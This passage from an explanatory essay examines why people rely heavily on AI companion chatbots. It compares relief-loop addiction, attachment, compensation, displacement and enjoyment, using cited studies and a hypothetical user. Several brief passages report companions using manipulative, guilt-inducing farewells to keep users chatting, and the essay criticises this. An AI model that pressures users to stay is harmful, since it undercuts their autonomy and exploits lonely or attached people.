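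Practice in tolerating distress addresses the loop more directly. When she is upset, Joan might wait ten minutes before opening the app, then twenty, and notice whether the feeling passes. In a 2013 trial, Richard Brown and colleagues gave this kind of training to some of 49 smokers whose earlier attempts to quit had failed within days. By the end of treatment, the trained smokers were more likely to have quit than those given standard treatment, but the advantage later faded. Joan may need to keep practising, and she will also need a better way to spend her evenings.

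In a 2018 study by Marco Venniro and colleagues, rats that had learned to take methamphetamine almost always chose time with another rat over the drug. They went back to the drug when the company was delayed or came with an electric shock. This suggests that a friend who lives nearby and doesn't mind being called could help Joan more than a monthly support group.

Users' posts suggest the same. Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that some people in the study by Shen and colleagues cut down by writing, drawing or taking up other hobbies. For those attached to a chatbot, building relationships with people helped most. The posts can't show whether these changes caused the improvement or became possible because the person already felt better.

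People may not always need to stop using AI companions completely. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but no previous addiction, who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he felt stressed and kept ruminating. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters, and to exclude romance. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

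This is one patient, and ten days is a short time. He was also seeing a psychiatrist and managing his use carefully, either of which could have helped. The outcome is still informative because he kept a source of comfort. If relief itself had been the problem, the sisters might have kept the problem going. It seems more likely that the romance was feeding an infatuation that caused much of his distress. Changing what someone does with a companion may sometimes work better than taking the companion away, particularly if they have few other sources of support.

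### Who should decide?

Some adults will object to all of these measures. They may prefer an AI relationship, know exactly what it is, and resent a company or government that treats their comfort as an illness. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user whose companion helped them realise they were transgender and gave them the confidence to come out. A chatbot that kept redirecting them to their family might have been much less helpful to someone like that.

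This is a good objection to banning companions for adults, because the evidence for addiction is weak. It doesn't work well against a ban on manipulative farewells, since pressure to stay makes it harder for people to act on their own decisions. Optional limits can also support autonomy. Many participants in Allcott's study chose to restrict their own future use, as Joan might if she wanted to be asleep by midnight.

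Children are a harder case because they have less control over their circumstances and less experience of managing distress. Stronger protection makes sense for them, but a lonely fourteen-year-old who loses an AI companion still needs somewhere to turn, and a school counsellor with a six-week waiting list would be a poor replacement for a companion that answered in seconds.

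## What else could explain heavy reliance?

People can rely heavily on an AI companion without being in a relief loop. They may be attached to it, or be making up for something missing from their lives. It may have crowded out other company, or they may simply enjoy it. These explanations fit much of the same evidence as the loop, but what would help depends on which one is right. If Joan is struggling mainly because her closest friend has moved abroad, she needs company more than practice in tolerating distress.

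### An ordinary bond

In attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain infants' bonds with their carers, distress makes people seek out someone who helps them feel safe. Adults do this with partners and close friends. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas argues that companion users show the four usual markers of attachment. They keep the companion close, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven"), become distressed if they lose it, and gain the confidence from it to do other things (a "secure base"). Replika users in one survey felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

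On the attachment view, it is normal to seek a companion when distressed, feel better with it and miss it afterwards. A toddler who falls over runs to her father, calms down in his arms and cries when he leaves, and nobody would call this addiction. During a ChatGPT outage that Yao and colleagues mention, some heavy users wrote that they felt "like a child who lost their mom in the grocery store". An addiction researcher might call that withdrawal, while an attachment researcher could take the comparison almost literally, as distress at separation.

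The two accounts differ over when reliance escalates. The relief loop can escalate even with a perfectly consistent companion. A toddler who trusts her father to be there wanders further from him, so a secure attachment should leave Joan freer to see other people. De Freitas expects clinging mainly when a companion is unreliable, for instance after an update changes its character. If he is right, Joan should seek more reassurance from a companion that is warm on some days and cold on others, even if it soothes her as well as ever on its good days.

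Of the four markers, the secure base best separates attachment from a relief loop, but De Freitas considers the evidence for it the most tentative, partly because researchers have rarely compared companions with other kinds of support. He cites a six-week study in which students with a wellbeing companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one.

### Something missing

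Daniel Kardefelt-Winther proposed the theory of compensatory internet use in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013). He argued that people go online to escape problems or relieve low moods, and that this can be a sensible choice even though it sometimes ends badly. Someone who plays games all night after losing a job may miss interviews, but the job loss explains the gaming better than a disorder does. Kardefelt-Winther at first doubted that gaming could seriously harm anyone. He changed his mind after meeting people it had harmed, but he still thought "addiction" was the wrong description.

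This explanation is close to Khantzian's self-medication hypothesis without the diagnosis. It predicts the trigger and relief links and is compatible with learning, so evidence that distressed people turn to companions supports it about as well as it supports the relief loop. But in this explanation, use escalates because of what happens in the person's life. Joan's use should grow when her life gets worse and shrink when it improves, whereas in the full relief loop, the use itself makes her evenings worse.

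Kardefelt-Winther also wanted researchers to study people's motives alongside their problems. In *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors*, Kardefelt-Winther (2014) pointed out that a trait may predict excessive use only because researchers examined it in isolation. Loneliness, for example, might matter only in people who play to escape it.

If compensation were the main explanation, motives such as escape should account for most of the link between depression and later dependence on AI. In the Chinese survey by Huang and colleagues, escape and social motives together accounted for only about an eighth of it. This is poor support for the compensation theory, although probably few of those adolescents were thinking of AI companions when they answered. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost everyone has some unmet need. To test it, researchers would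 have to say in advance which need a companion meets, then see whether use falls when something else meets that need.

### Less room for other people

Heavy use can displace other activities even when the user feels no distress or craving. If Pete spends Friday evenings with his detective story instead of at the pub, his friends may eventually stop inviting him, even though he was never unhappy and could have stopped at any time.

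Companions may reduce human contact in ways other than taking up time. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, suggests that people may come to see companions as more attentive than real people, then find real people disappointing and feel less motivated to seek them out. De Freitas adds that people can give companions the care they would otherwise give to others. This leads him to a testable prediction that those who feel most responsible for their companion will lose the most human contact, even compared with people who get just as much comfort from theirs.

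The solitary dinners in the French trial are the best evidence for displacement. A survey of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England, described in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026), is evidence against it. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also got help from friends, family or professionals. About two thirds still wanted more support, which fits compensation better than displacement. But a student who still talks to her friends may do so much less often than before, and a single survey wouldn't show the change.

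Displacement alone can explain part of the escalation in use, because it can make people lonelier. But it doesn't explain why people would open a companion app when they're in a bad mood, or why they would feel better afterwards.

### Because it's fun

Fantasy, play and novelty can reward use directly. This is positive reinforcement, and it explains Pete's habit without reference to his mood. It may also explain much of the heaviest use, since escapist role-play was the largest category in Shen and colleagues' study of self-described addicts. Erotic role-play is another source of pleasure that doesn't require prior distress.

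If enjoyment drives use, people should return soonest after the conversations they enjoyed most, whether or not those conversations soothed them. They should also spend less time with the companion when a story gets dull, whereas incentive sensitisation predicts that they would keep coming back.

Enjoyment and relief are hard to separate in practice, because an absorbing story can also help someone forget a bad day. Yao and colleagues criticise compensatory theory for overlooking the pleasure of the conversation. When Dagnino and colleagues grouped studies by what their questionnaires measured, both escapism and enjoyable absorption were associated with compulsive use. Loneliness was associated with both compulsive use and emotional dependence, so finding that heavy users are lonely does little to show which explanation is right.

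### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the five links.

| | Trigger | Relief | Learning | Escalation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reinforcement | Yes | Yes | From relief | As relief shrinks or use adds to distress | Yes |
| Attachment | Yes | Yes | Comfort builds trust in one companion | If the companion is unreliable | Grief for that companion |
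| Compensation | Yes | Yes | Possible | If life gets worse | The original problem returns |
| Displacement | No | No | No | Loneliness may grow | Loneliness, if other contact has gone |
| Enjoyment | No | Only as a side effect | From pleasure | While it stays fun | Disappointment or boredom |

Three further observations would separate them better.

| | If the life problem is solved | If a similar companion replaces the old one | Moods that precede use |
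|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reinforcement | Use falls, unless it now causes its own distress | Quick relief | Bad |
| Attachment | Contact continues, with less need for comfort | Little relief until a new bond forms | Any, but especially bad |
| Compensation | Use falls | Relief, if it meets the same need | Bad |
| Displacement | Use may continue from routine | Little distress to relieve | Any |
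| Enjoyment | Use continues | Works if it is as entertaining | Good, neutral or bored |

Solving the life problem does not always show whether compensation or a relief loop explains heavy use. Compensation predicts that Joan will use the app less once she has company again. A relief loop in its early stages predicts the same, because she would have less distress to relieve. The predictions differ only once use has begun to cause distress of its own. The teenagers who drifted away from Character.AI after making friends had apparently not reached that point.

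How soon a substitute companion comforts Joan can help distinguish grief for the old companion from missing the relief it gave. If the substitute calmed her on the first evening, she was probably missing the relief. Comfort that came only after six weeks would be consistent with grief, since people can become attached to someone new.

Comparing moods requires some care. Suppose that in 100 evenings Joan has 20 bad ones and opens the app on 60% of them, but on only 20% of the other 80:

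20 × 0.6 = 12

80 × 0.2 = 16

A bad evening triples the chance that she will open the app, but most of her 28 sessions follow an ordinary mood. A researcher who looked only at sessions might therefore conclude that she uses it for fun. If all her evenings were ordinary, she would still open it 20 times, so distress accounts for the other 8 sessions. Enjoyment or routine could explain those 20. The 8 sessions alone wouldn't show whether a relief loop, attachment or compensation caused them, since all three predict more use on bad evenings.

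### The case against calling it addiction

Some researchers think calling heavy chatbot use an "addiction" does more harm than good. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) point out that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics. By early 2025, researchers had published at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for drug addiction. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that the label needs convincing evidence of harm, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. Using the label anyway could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

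Much of the evidence about people who try to stop and fail has appeared since then. It makes impaired control in some users more plausible. But it comes mostly from people who chose to post about their problems, so it still doesn't meet the standard that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues set.

A newer review reaches a similar conclusion about both addiction and attachment. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots published or posted between 2010 and 2025, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They compared what each study had measured with strict definitions. An attachment had to serve all four functions that De Freitas lists, and an addiction had to show signs such as lost control or continued use despite harm. The studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with AI, but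 not that these bonds amount to attachment or to a distinct behavioural addiction.

De Freitas and the reviewers disagree partly because they ask for different evidence. He draws his evidence for the four markers from separate studies, using interviews for closeness, forum posts for distress at loss, and experiments for comfort. These studies suggest that each marker occurs among companion users, but they don't show that the same people have all four. For example, in one of the review's 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, about 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot. These figures are evidence about comfort, but not about a secure base or loss of control.

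The review is a good reason not to assume that either label fits, but it is weak evidence that neither does. The records of the original search had been lost, so the team rechecked each source, dropped two and added one, and the final set isn't exhaustive. Other reviewers have also found little strong research. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

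Part of the dispute is about definitions. In 2017, Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and colleagues proposed that a behaviour shouldn't count as an addiction if it is a coping strategy, whereas Koob puts relief from bad feelings at the centre of addiction. Under the 2017 rule, Joan could never be addicted to her companion, however badly things went, because she uses it to cope. The rule makes sense for a student who games heavily until exams are over, but it seems too strong in general, because plenty of people who drink to cope become alcoholics.

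### Harm without a diagnosis

Shen and colleagues reply to the critics that a problem can hurt people whether or not it has a diagnosis. Vasiliu similarly thinks that chatbots can produce patterns resembling behavioural addiction in people who could not be diagnosed. This seems right, because negative reinforcement is a way of learning, whereas calling something an addiction is a judgement about how severe it is. Psychologists use the same process to explain why phobias last. Someone who is afraid of lifts takes the stairs, feels relieved, and never finds out that the lift was safe. They may miss out on a job on the twentieth floor because of this habit, even though people wouldn't call it an addiction.

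Even without the label, anyone who claims there is a harmful loop still has to show that relief brings people back and that their continued use makes their lives worse. Vasiliu's example is the grief and anger that followed Replika's removal of erotic role-play, which he likens to withdrawal, but attachment explains that reaction at least as well.

### How the explanations combine

Attachment could strengthen a relief loop by making one companion the preferred source of comfort. A sympathetic sentence from Joan's companion might lower her distress by 4 points, while the same sentence from an unfamiliar chatbot lowers it by 2. The more her comfort depends on who is speaking, the fewer alternatives she has, which is one of the conditions for escalation. De Freitas also predicts that guilt-inducing farewells will keep people in the conversation longest when they are already attached, because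 leaving then means giving up a comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

Loneliness and insecure attachment may also combine to increase reliance. In a survey of 277 active companion users by Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), loneliness predicted intimacy with the companion, and the strength of that link depended on how insecurely attached people were. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes another study in which people who worried about rejection reported more problematic use. Both studies measured people at a single point in time, so heavy use could also have made people more insecure.

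The main explanation could also change over time. In January, after her friend moves abroad, Joan uses the app to make up for the lost company. By March she is fond of the companion and finds other chatbots irritating. By June her sister has stopped expecting calls, and quiet evenings are harder than they were in January. A new friend might have been enough to end her reliance in January, but by June she would also need to reconnect with her sister, and she might grieve for the companion when she stopped using it.
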